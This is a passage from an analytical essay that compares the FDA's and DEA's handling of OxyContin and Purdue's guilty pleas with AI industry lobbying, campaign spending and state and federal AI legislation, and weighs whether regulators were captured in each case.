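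That last change excluded patients with short-lived pain, but it also described long-term treatment, for which Purdue had no good evidence. The new label was inconsistent about addiction. It acknowledged that no data established how often chronic pain patients became addicted, but sales representatives could still quote another sentence from it, cited by Egilman and colleagues, which states that addiction in properly managed patients "has been reported to be rare".

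### The DEA's quotas and the law of 2016

The DEA could limit how much oxycodone Purdue bought, regardless of how much doctors prescribed. It granted the company's first request in 1996 and approved increases for several years. When sales rose dramatically, it began asking Purdue to justify its requests, and later granted less than the company asked for. DEA officials told GAO that they had no direct measure of how much of the drug patients legitimately needed. They relied on data such as sales and stocks. This is a serious weakness if marketing persuades doctors to prescribe too much, because the DEA then mistakes the extra prescriptions for extra need and raises the quota.

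In April 2001 the DEA adopted an action plan for OxyContin, its first aimed at a single brand of drug. Over the next two fiscal years it opened 257 investigations involving OxyContin and made 302 arrests, including several doctors and pharmacists. These measures dealt with people who sold or prescribed the drug illegally, but did little about lawful prescriptions from doctors who believed what Purdue had told them. The total national quota for oxycodone kept rising and peaked in 2013.

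Congress then narrowed the DEA's power to suspend a company's registration immediately, which stops its shipments. The agency could do this if it found an imminent danger to public health or safety. The Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016 defined such a danger as a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse. That is hard to show for a wholesaler, whose tablets may change hands several times before they hurt anyone. Joe Rannazzisi, the former DEA official, accused the industry of lobbying for the law to weaken enforcement. Its supporters said that companies needed a clear standard and that sudden suspensions could cut patients off from their medicine.

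Regulated companies sought a law that made their regulator's work harder, which is closer to the strict definition of capture than anything on the 1995 label. Proving capture would still require evidence that the lobbying changed the law's text and that the public lost more from it than patients gained. The law came four years after opioid prescribing peaked, so it cannot explain why regulators were slow at the start.

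The DEA has had its own revolving door. Louis Milione left the agency in 2017 after 21 years and then consulted for drug companies for four years, according to Cheddar's *DEA's No. 2 quits amid reports of previous consulting work*. He returned in 2021 as deputy to the agency's head. PBS's *DEA official resigns amid reports of previous Big Pharma consulting work* names Purdue as one of his clients. Like the 2016 law, these moves came too late to have affected the early quotas.

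### McKinsey's work for both sides

The consulting firm McKinsey advised opioid makers while it was also working for the FDA. The Opioid Industry Documents Archive's *McKinsey Documents* (2024) shows that McKinsey did not tell the FDA about this conflict, but stressed its access to regulators when selling its services to Purdue. In October 2008 it presented Purdue with options for responding to a safety programme that the FDA had proposed for OxyContin. These included accepting the FDA's request, delaying the agency by legal means and withdrawing some high-dose tablets.

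McKinsey was supposed to keep its work for drug companies separate from its work for regulators. ABI's *McKinsey Opened a Door in Its Firewall Between Pharma Clients and Regulators* describes how Jeff Smith, a McKinsey partner, nonetheless took on an assignment in December 2017 to help Purdue reorganise its business.

The FDA could not guard against McKinsey's conflict of interest because it did not know about it. Wright's move, by contrast, was public. A consultant in McKinsey's position could pass a regulator's thinking to a company, or shape the regulator's advice to suit a client. The 2008 presentation shows that McKinsey was helping Purdue consider resisting the FDA, but it does not show that the firm used confidential information or changed any FDA decision.

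### The fear of leaving patients in pain

Regulators also hesitated because they thought restrictions would hurt patients. On 30 and 31 January 2002, six months after the boxed warning, the FDA asked a committee of outside experts how to manage the risks of opioids. The abuse was national news by then. By Jenkins's account, the members agreed that opioids were essential and that medicine had made great progress in removing the stigma of using them. They warned that restrictions had a substantial likelihood of hurting legitimate patients and reversing that progress.

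The DEA took a similar position in October 2001, when it joined 21 pain and health organisations in a statement calling for a balance between preventing abuse and keeping opioids available to patients. A police agency has little reason to favour drug companies, so this suggests that concern about untreated pain had spread well beyond people paid by the industry.

The concern was legitimate, and later restrictions left some patients without relief. But the committee was weighing a visible benefit against a risk that, according to the label, had not been measured. Most restrictions would have done more harm than good if addiction was rare, but many would have been justified if about one in eleven long-term patients developed dependence or an opioid use disorder, as later research suggests. Companies had paid to spread the belief that addiction was rare, so they could have influenced how the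 committee weighed benefit against risk without speaking to any of its members. That would be a form of information capture, though Jenkins's account does not show where the members' beliefs came from.

### Was the FDA captured?

The reason drug regulators were slow to act matters to anyone designing a regulator for AI. Rules against taking industry jobs might stop a reviewer from doing a company favours, but they would not have led anyone to test the crushed tablets.

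The public interest required that Purdue's 1995 label contain only claims supported by evidence. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* (Bavli, 2023) argues that the label's sentence about absorption failed the FDA's own standard for accurate information. An FDA official later called the wording "unfortunate". Limited powers and scarce staff are poor excuses, because the agency could have deleted the sentence without more of either.

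To count as capture, decisions must also have repeatedly favoured the industry because of its efforts. The best evidence is that Wright twice sided with Purdue against other FDA staff in 1993, over the crushed tablets and the arthritis study, according to Esch and to Egilman and colleagues. These disagreements show that some FDA staff would have decided differently. But both cases involve the same reviewer and the same drug, and he may have overruled his colleagues because he thought they were wrong.

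Wright's beliefs seem to have been sincere. In 2003 he testified that he still thought addiction to OxyContin was rare. He relied on a government guideline, which relied on Porter and Jick's letter about hospital patients. He was working for Purdue by then and had a reason to say this, but many doctors with no such reason had made the same mistake. Honest error can explain why the FDA believed the theory of slow absorption, but it explains less well why the agency approved the claim without a test that one of its own scientists had requested.

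Purdue doesn't appear to have controlled the FDA's later conduct. The agency added the boxed warning to OxyContin first, although the company wanted all opioids treated equally. Weak advertising law, staff shortages, poor data and the new requirement for legal sign-off explain most of the remaining delays. Industry lobbying may have contributed to some of those conditions, but that needs separate proof.

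Bavli concludes that the label was a preventable error for which the FDA is partly to blame, and treats regulatory capture only as a possibility. The evidence supports little more than that. Strong capture, in which the public would have been better off with no FDA or a new one, is unlikely. Weak capture of the original review is plausible but not proved, and the FDA's internal records of how the sentence got onto the label could still change that assessment.

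Canada's experience suggests that a regulator can fail in much the same way without an official like Curtis Wright. Health Canada also approved misleading information about OxyContin, and it could see in 2001 that the FDA had removed similar claims. Bavli found that Health Canada took more than ten years to update its own version and that the update was inadequate. Its officials believed that abuse of the drug was largely an American problem, and they regarded the drug industry as a partner in regulation.

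## Industry influence on AI rules and regulators

The FDA was slow to correct OxyContin's label, but it had the power to refuse approval of the drug. No American agency has that power over a general-purpose AI model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because the developer decides when to release it. An AI company therefore has little reason to court an official like Curtis Wright and much more reason to influence whether lawmakers pass rules, how strict those rules are and whether any agency can enforce them. The closest opioid precedents are the 2016 law that narrowed the DEA's powers and the $750,000 that Purdue budgeted in 1999 to influence prescribing rules in triplicate states.

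### A regulator for X-ray software but not for chatbots

Some AI products do need approval. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that by early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The agency can recall such a device, order changes to its label or withdraw its authorisation. None of these devices used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Software sold for reading X-rays must satisfy the FDA, but a general chatbot usually does not have to, even if it answers millions of medical questions. The most capable models operate mainly under their developers' voluntary commitments.

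*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses a definition of regulatory capture that applies even where no regulator exists. Under this definition, the harmful outcome that industry brings about can be a weak rule or no rule at all. "Capture" is not an obvious fit for the second case, but the definition seems reasonable because a company that prevents a regulator from being created may gain more than one that influences a regulator's decisions.

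But the wider definition makes capture harder to prove, because AI has no statute like the FDA's to judge the outcome against. Experts questioned by Wei and colleagues named 14 goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, encouraging innovation and providing legal certainty. Someone who thinks a bill would have done more harm than good will regard its defeat as good policy, whoever lobbied against it. "Influence" is therefore the safer word for most of what AI companies do in politics.

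### Two attempts to study capture

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers gave interviewees a list of channels through which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or steering what officials discuss and in what terms, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine. Only four interviewees pointed to donations and gifts.

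Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. They were more concerned about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that protect large companies from competitors. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, who might have answered differently. The interviews also took place before AI companies and their investors began spending heavily on elections, so the interviewees' low ranking of donations is out of date.

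In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a much more alarming conclusion and call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They drew up a list of 27 "capture mechanisms" and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. But they state that their study does not measure how far capture has gone, and it can't be inferred from the count. Their list includes exaggerating what a technology can do, complaining of unfair treatment and breaking existing laws, none of which requires a regulator to change a decision. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the researchers had assembled on the subject. Two people read each article separately, and in 35 articles they initially identified no mechanism in common, though they then discussed their differences and agreed on a final list.

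The study is more useful as a catalogue of methods and arguments. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 per cent of the articles. That fits the interviewees' emphasis on agenda-setting, since a company that persuades officials that every rule hinders innovation may not need to lobby against each one.

### Lobbying

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). They earned $37.2 million of that in the last quarter, 38 per cent more than a year earlier. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that 11 technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, up 10 per cent on the first half of 2025. Six of those companies,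 including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, paid 324 lobbyists between April and June, or about three for every five members of Congress.

The older technology companies still spend the most on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). But spending by the newer AI companies is growing faster. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in that quarter, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

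These figures measure lobbying effort rather than success, and they cover every subject on which a company lobbies. Meta's total includes its work on children's online safety, where Issue One accuses it of trying to insert legal immunity into a bill. Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Companies also want different things. The Project On Government Oversight acknowledges that some of them favour more oversight, although the head of one campaign group told it for the same article that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

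Disclosures also leave out what lobbyists ask for in private. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive privately. Opposition from trade associations can be particularly effective because officials may take it for the view of a whole industry.

### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of it went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The money went to opposing sides, although the Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on such money, presents the total as an industry drowning out the public.

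Leading the Future, the main network against state AI regulation, wants one federal law to override state AI laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs with this backing as trying to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. The rival network, Public First, wants binding safety rules for the most advanced developers. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm.

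The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state lawmaker who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. About a week before the Democratic primary in June, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Bores and that groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him. The two networks' spending on the race eventually reached $21.3 million, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

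Bores lost, but money alone is a poor explanation, because his supporters appear to have spent more than Leading the Future did. The group's spending could still deter other lawmakers. A state lawmaker considering an AI bill now knows that the bill may attract millions of dollars in hostile advertisements, and may not be able to count on Anthropic to pay for a reply. Bores warned of this effect, but nobody has measured it.

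Gage finds that Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered in the November general election. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) counts only the South Carolina Senate race as competitive, which the group also lost. Over the whole election cycle, AI-focused super PACs that favoured safety rules or opposed the industry's political influence outspent those that opposed regulation by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

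Public First had an interest in saying so, and its results were mixed. Most of the Democrats it backed won and most of its Republicans lost, as one would expect in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The results show that AI money could not overcome a national swing, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it influences officeholders. By late October only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to The Intercept's analysis. Much of the rest went to primaries, and several of Leading the Future's candidates won safe seats. The network ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028.

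The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. Such arrangements make it harder to identify who paid and to determine what the money achieved. A watchdog group alleges that this one violates federal disclosure rules.

### People who move between companies and government

Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of the revolving door in the 100 articles they analyzed. Six were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the cases, an official still held a stake in a company while in office. They also cite Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, who became a shareholder and adviser at the AI company Mistral.

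Officials with different views on regulation have moved in both directions between the US government and the AI industry. Sriram Krishnan came to the White House as an AI adviser from Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders later funded Leading the Future. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. She left the government in 2025 and joined Anthropic.

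Kelly and Wright both went to work for companies whose products their agencies had examined. But Wright had led a review that could have kept OxyContin off the market, while Kelly's institute had no power to block a model. There is no public evidence that the institute did Anthropic a favour. A ban on such moves might leave the government short of people who understand advanced AI, and more dependent on what companies tell it.

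Executives can gain influence without changing jobs. Issue One reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen all sit on a White House advisory council on AI. They can put their case to the administration directly, while a parent who believes a chatbot harmed their child does not have the same access. Their access does not show that the council has changed any policy.

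### Voluntary tests and company information

Under the agreements of August 2024, the AI Safety Institute could test major new models before and after release and suggest improvements, which the companies did not have to accept. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. It also told the centre to oppose foreign rules that it considers a needless burden on American technology.

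Those two jobs can conflict. If the centre published a finding that an American model is dangerous, a foreign government might use it to justify the kind of rule the centre is supposed to oppose. Wei and colleagues say that giving an agency two mandates can lead to capture, because the agency may fulfil only one. The centre, like METR, also needs the companies' cooperation to see their models. None of this shows that the centre has softened a finding, but it would have less reason to do so if it had a legal right to access.

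Officials without that right must rely heavily on what companies choose to tell them. Anthropic's letter to Congress about its models' break-ins is an example of information control, although the company had also published a fuller account.

The best evidence against information capture comes from *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). Anyone can send written comments to a federal agency when it proposes a rule or asks for advice, so if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, it should appear in these comments. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against hand-labelled documents.

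Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. A business would cite about four sources in a comment of typical length, and a university nearly ten. Businesses mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues conclude there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

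The word "alone" matters because trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses and over three times as many legal sources. A company can also describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and officials may find that more persuasive than a list of papers. The study measured what people sent to agencies, not what the agencies did with it. Tran and colleagues point out that companies have an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

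### California's SB 1047

California came closest to giving a government real power over advanced models. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold no model on the market was then known to have crossed. Developers would have had to prevent their models from causing "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The original bill would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

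Most of the industry, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, saying it would hurt start-ups and developers who release their models for anyone to modify. Several Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed it. Supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply.

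In July 2024 Anthropic asked for the bill to drop its proposed new agency, the Frontier Model Division. It also wrote that the state should mostly penalise companies after a catastrophe, or when one was imminent, instead of enforcing detailed safety practices beforehand. Wiener accepted many of these requests in August. The amended bill removed the agency and the perjury clause, and it limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain of this.

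The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them, which might give the public a false sense of security while missing smaller models that were just as dangerous.

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on what to do instead. Fei-Fei Li, one of its three leaders, had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Despite this conflict of interest, the group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, reporting of dangerous incidents and checks by outsiders. Wiener put much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

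| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers with such large models and over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down completely | No duty |
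| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, for a first violation | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do, while SB 1047 would have held them to a standard of care. SB 1047 would also have allowed much larger fines, up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model trained with $1 billion of computing power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote.

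Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to federal testing or to the European Union's code of practice. Several trade associations still opposed the bill. New York enacted the law that Bores had sponsored in December 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

Companies clearly sought weaker rules and got them, and the August 2024 amendments followed Anthropic's letter closely enough to show its influence. It is less clear that the public was harmed, as it would be in regulatory capture. SB 1047 would have let outsiders inspect companies regularly, which SB 53 does not, but Newsom's objection about smaller models was serious, and people with no stake in the industry shared it. There is also no public evidence that lobbying, rather than this objection, decided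 the veto. If the industry had captured the state, California would probably not have passed SB 53.

### Looser rules in Europe

The European Union already has a broad AI law, so companies there have tried to change and delay its duties. People whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described efforts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open models and to raise the threshold at which a model counts as advanced. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. AI in some already regulated products would have until August 2028.

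Birhane and colleagues see this as the Commission adopting the industry's demands uncritically. Access was indeed lopsided, since 77 per cent of the AI meetings that senior Commission officials registered in 2023 were with industry. But the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were also late, which is a good reason for some delay. The AI Act states two purposes, protecting people and promoting the use of AI. Critics can judge the changes against these purposes, but each side can cite the one it prefers.

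### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government has mostly moved away from binding rules. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, according to a count cited by the Project On Government Oversight. None has become a law requiring general-purpose models to be approved before release.

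Leading the Future and other opponents of state regulation argue that companies can't reasonably comply with 50 different laws. This is a fair concern, especially for small companies. But if Congress overrides state laws without replacing them, there will be no rules instead of a single national set. Wei and colleagues describe weak federal policy displacing stronger state policies as one form capture can take.

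In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1, and a later attempt to attach a similar one to a defence bill also failed. In an executive order in December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law, although Birhane and colleagues describe the order as banning state AI regulation.

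States kept passing laws on chatbots, about 16 of them in 2026, after California passed one of the first in October 2025. California's law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a person.

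These laws are good evidence that the industry does not control state legislatures, but their number doesn't show how demanding they are. On the day he signed the California law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless they could rule out certain harms. Technology companies had lobbied hard against it. Newsom said it might lead to a total ban on children's use of such products. Protecting children is also unusually popular, and in his order Trump told officials to exempt child safety laws from the federal override they were drafting. The states' success with chatbots may therefore not extend to rules on the most powerful models.

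The midterms have made a federal safety law more likely. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that would require testing and approval of the most powerful models and override fewer state laws than the FRONTIER Act, now before the House. This is one journalist's forecast from the morning after the election, and Trump would probably still have to sign the bill. If it passes, the United States would have an AI regulator with a power to refuse products similar to the FDA's, and companies would have a new reason to influence its staff.

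### Do safety-minded companies want rules that hurt their rivals?

Critics such as David Sacks accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules that only it could easily meet. A version of this charge is plausible. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend as much. Anthropic was publishing a safety framework and system cards before SB 53 required them, so the law cost it little, while a rival that had done less would have had to catch up. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that when policymakers focus on the harms of a new technology, industry lobbyists can more easily bend the resulting rules to their advantage.

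The details of the California bills don't fit well with the charge that companies use AI rules against competitors. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it does little to keep new companies out. Anthropic asked for SB 1047 to be weakened by removing the new agency and the penalties that applied before any harm, which a company that wanted to burden its rivals would have had less reason to do. The tactic of using AI rules against competitors came up in only three of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, and one expert thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

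The company's motives also matter less than the critics suggest, because a rule has to be judged by what it would do. Purdue had commercial reasons for wanting the FDA to treat every opioid alike in 2001, but stronger warnings on other opioids would also have helped patients. Those who oppose AI rules have money at stake too, since Leading the Future's donors include investors in AI companies who would profit from lighter regulation.

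## What companies knew and what the courts brought out

Purdue told doctors for years that OxyContin was less risky than other opioids, while its own staff had evidence that it was not. Most of that evidence became public only because prosecutors, states and journalists obtained it through the courts. AI companies now face lawsuits too, but most are at an early stage, so plaintiffs' claims about what these companies knew are mostly still allegations.

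### What Purdue admitted in 2007

In May 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, a Purdue affiliate, pleaded guilty to the felony of misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. Misbranding means selling a drug with false or misleading labelling, which legally includes sales brochures, videos and article reprints as well as the official label. *Facts supporting call for a criminal investigation of Purdue Pharma in Canada* reprints the agreed statement of facts that the company signed. The statement covers December 1995 to June 2001, when OxyContin brought in about $2.8 billion.

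Purdue admitted that it had no clinical study showing that OxyContin was less addictive, less subject to abuse or less likely to cause withdrawal than other painkillers. In an October 1995 review, an FDA medical reviewer had found the drug about as good as ordinary oxycodone and written, "I would not allow a 'better' claim." Some Purdue supervisors knew of the review. Company staff still told doctors that OxyContin caused less euphoria and that they could use it to "weed out" addicts. They also told some doctors that the oxycodone was harder to extract for injection, although Purdue had extracted about 68 per cent of it from a 10-milligram tablet in its own study.

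Purdue also revived a claim it had told the FDA it was dropping. Its draft launch material said OxyContin produced "fewer peaks and valleys" in blood levels of the drug than ordinary oxycodone. The FDA suggested that Purdue show both drugs on the graph so that readers could judge, and in January 1996 Purdue replied that it had deleted the claim. In December 1998 a pharmacist working for Purdue taught much the same claim to all its district sales managers, using a graph that did not show the actual trial data. From 1999 the company let some new sales representatives draw their own versions of the graph during training.

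The clearest record of what Purdue knew concerns withdrawal. In March 2000 a medical journal published an article, partly drafted by Purdue staff, about arthritis patients who took OxyContin with scheduled breaks. The article suggested that patients on less than 60 milligrams a day could stop abruptly. A year earlier, a British affiliate had sent Purdue an analysis that listed eight patients in the study with possible withdrawal symptoms. According to the analysis, some of them might only have felt their pain return, but it was "safer to over report, than under report".

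Purdue sent the article to its whole sales force in June 2000 as a sales aid. In February 2001 a further review listed 11 of the study's 106 patients with possible withdrawal symptoms. An employee asked whether these data were worth writing up or would "add to the current negative press". The supervisor replied, "I would not write it up at this point." Between that review and the end of June 2001, Purdue gave its representatives 10,615 copies of the article.

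The episode is so damaging because Purdue kept distributing the article after it had the correction and had decided not to publish it. The number of patients, 11 in 106, is not alarming, since any opioid can cause physical dependence.

### Who paid, and who was never charged

Three executives also pleaded guilty to misbranding, but only as a misdemeanour. They were Michael Friedman, the former chief executive, Howard Udell, the chief legal officer, and Paul Goldenheim, the former chief scientific officer. A court can convict a responsible corporate officer of this misdemeanour without proof that the officer knew of the offence, and the three did not agree that they had known everything in the company's statement.

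The Purdue executives paid $34.5 million between them and avoided prison. Judge Jones, who accepted the deal in *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc*, called prison a close question but thought it inappropriate without proof that the executives had known of the wrongdoing. The company agreed to pay about $600 million, roughly a fifth of its revenue from OxyContin over the period. Only $500,000 of that was the criminal fine, the legal maximum. Most of the rest was forfeited revenue and money to settle civil claims.

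Prosecutors recommended felony charges against all three executives in 2006, after a four-year investigation, but senior Justice Department officials did not support the charges, according to a New York Times investigation reproduced in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Origins of an Epidemic*. The prosecutors believed that Purdue had continued to market OxyContin as less prone to abuse despite reports that people were crushing and snorting it. According to Advisory Board (2018), defence lawyers presented evidence that they said showed the executives had not known of the misuse before 2000. The guilty plea establishes only that supervisors in different parts of the company had received reports of abuse by March 2000. Prosecutors alleged that the company knew earlier, but no jury has heard their case.

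The agreed statement also left out names, attributing the decision not to correct doctors' belief that oxycodone was weaker than morphine to "certain" supervisors and employees. In 2019 ProPublica published a sealed deposition that Richard Sackler had given in 2015. It showed that Friedman had put the decision to Sackler in a May 1997 email and that Sackler had replied, "I agree with you." Sackler testified that "stronger" in these emails meant more frightening, not more potent, and Purdue pointed out that the label gave the drug's true strength. That explanation is hard to reconcile with another executive's email to Sackler, saying that doctors were using OxyContin earlier for non-cancer pain because they thought oxycodone was weaker.

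### The second guilty plea

In November 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to three more felonies. The US Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* dates the start of the main conspiracy to May 2007, the month of the first plea. Until at least March 2017, Purdue told the DEA that it had an effective programme to keep its drugs off the illegal market, while promoting them to more than 100 prescribers it had good reason to think were supplying that market. It also used those prescribers' prescriptions to argue for bigger manufacturing quotas, so the DEA's quota decisions rested partly on misleading data from the company it regulated.

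Purdue also admitted paying two doctors through its speaker programme to get them to prescribe more. In 2016 it paid Practice Fusion, an electronic health records company, for recommending its opioids to doctors.

The penalties against Purdue totalled about $8.3 billion. *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (Mulvihill, 2026) reports that the government agreed to collect only $225 million of this, so that more of the company's money would go to the states, local governments and tribes suing it. The Sacklers separately paid $225 million to settle civil claims, without admitting liability. Judge Madeline Cox Arleo imposed the sentence on 28 April 2026, after about five hours of statements from victims and bereaved families. Prosecutors had charged no individuals in the case, and Arleo, who had sent dealers to prison for selling OxyContin, remarked that "those who started the epidemic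 will not serve a sentence".

### How settlements kept the files closed

West Virginia could have exposed much of this in 2004. It had sued Purdue in 2001 and obtained thousands of pages of memos, sales notes and marketing plans. Judge Booker Stephens ruled that this evidence could persuade a jury that the company had misled doctors, but he sealed it because both sides had asked him to. Purdue then settled for $10 million. Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) found that at least 16 other judges had allowed Purdue to file documents under seal without explanation in cases from 2001 to 2007.

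Everyone in the courtroom had a reason to agree to secrecy. Purdue wanted to protect its reputation. The state wanted the documents quickly, and its chief deputy attorney general later described accepting secrecy as routine in a case against a large company. Judges have crowded schedules and seldom object when both sides agree. No one in the courtroom represented the doctors and patients who could have used the information.

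Even the FDA could not always see the files. Philip Thomas, a lawyer suing Purdue in Mississippi, asked a judge to let him send the agency 21 of the company's documents. Purdue argued that they were trade secrets, and in 2010 the judge agreed. Purdue later said it had given the FDA "all or most" of them.

In Kentucky the secrecy nearly became permanent. The state settled with Purdue for $24 million in 2015 and agreed to destroy or return the 17 million documents it had received, according to the Opioid Industry Documents Archive's *Kentucky Opioid Litigation Documents*. (PBS's *Purdue's secret OxyContin papers should be released, appeals court rules* gives the figure as 17 million pages.) Some copies survived in a county courthouse. In 2016 the news organisation STAT asked the court to unseal them, and it won in 2019 after Purdue appealed.

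In 2016, the Los Angeles Times showed from leaked copies of sealed records that OxyContin often wore off in less than 12 hours. Purdue had known this from trials before the launch. When doctors began prescribing the drug more than twice a day, the company told its sales representatives to get them to return to 12-hour dosing and to recommend a larger dose. Purdue replied to the newspaper that the drug "has been deemed safe and effective for 12-hour dosing" and that it had given the FDA everything the agency required.

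Reuters counts 245,000 opioid deaths in the 12 years between the West Virginia ruling and the leak. That count doesn't show how many deaths earlier disclosure would have prevented, because it includes deaths from heroin and fentanyl, and nobody knows how many doctors would have changed their prescribing. But the sealed documents contradicted the main reason for buying OxyContin, so it is reasonable to think that releasing them earlier would have reduced sales.

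### The bankruptcy and what remains of Purdue

Purdue no longer exists. It filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and in 2024 the Supreme Court rejected its first settlement plan, which would have shielded the Sacklers even from people who had not agreed to give up their claims. According to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, a judge confirmed a new plan on 18 November 2025 and it took effect on 1 May 2026. The new plan is worth $7.4 billion and protects the Sacklers only from people who accept its payments.

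Mulvihill reports that the Sacklers will pay up to $7 billion over 15 years, while Colliander (2026), in *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*, puts their share at about $6.5 billion. The Wisconsin Department of Justice lists a first payment of $1.5 billion and further payments totalling about $1.4 billion by May 2029, so more than half of the family's money will arrive after that. The family received about $10.7 billion from Purdue between 2008 and 2018, though it said that nearly half went on taxes for the business.

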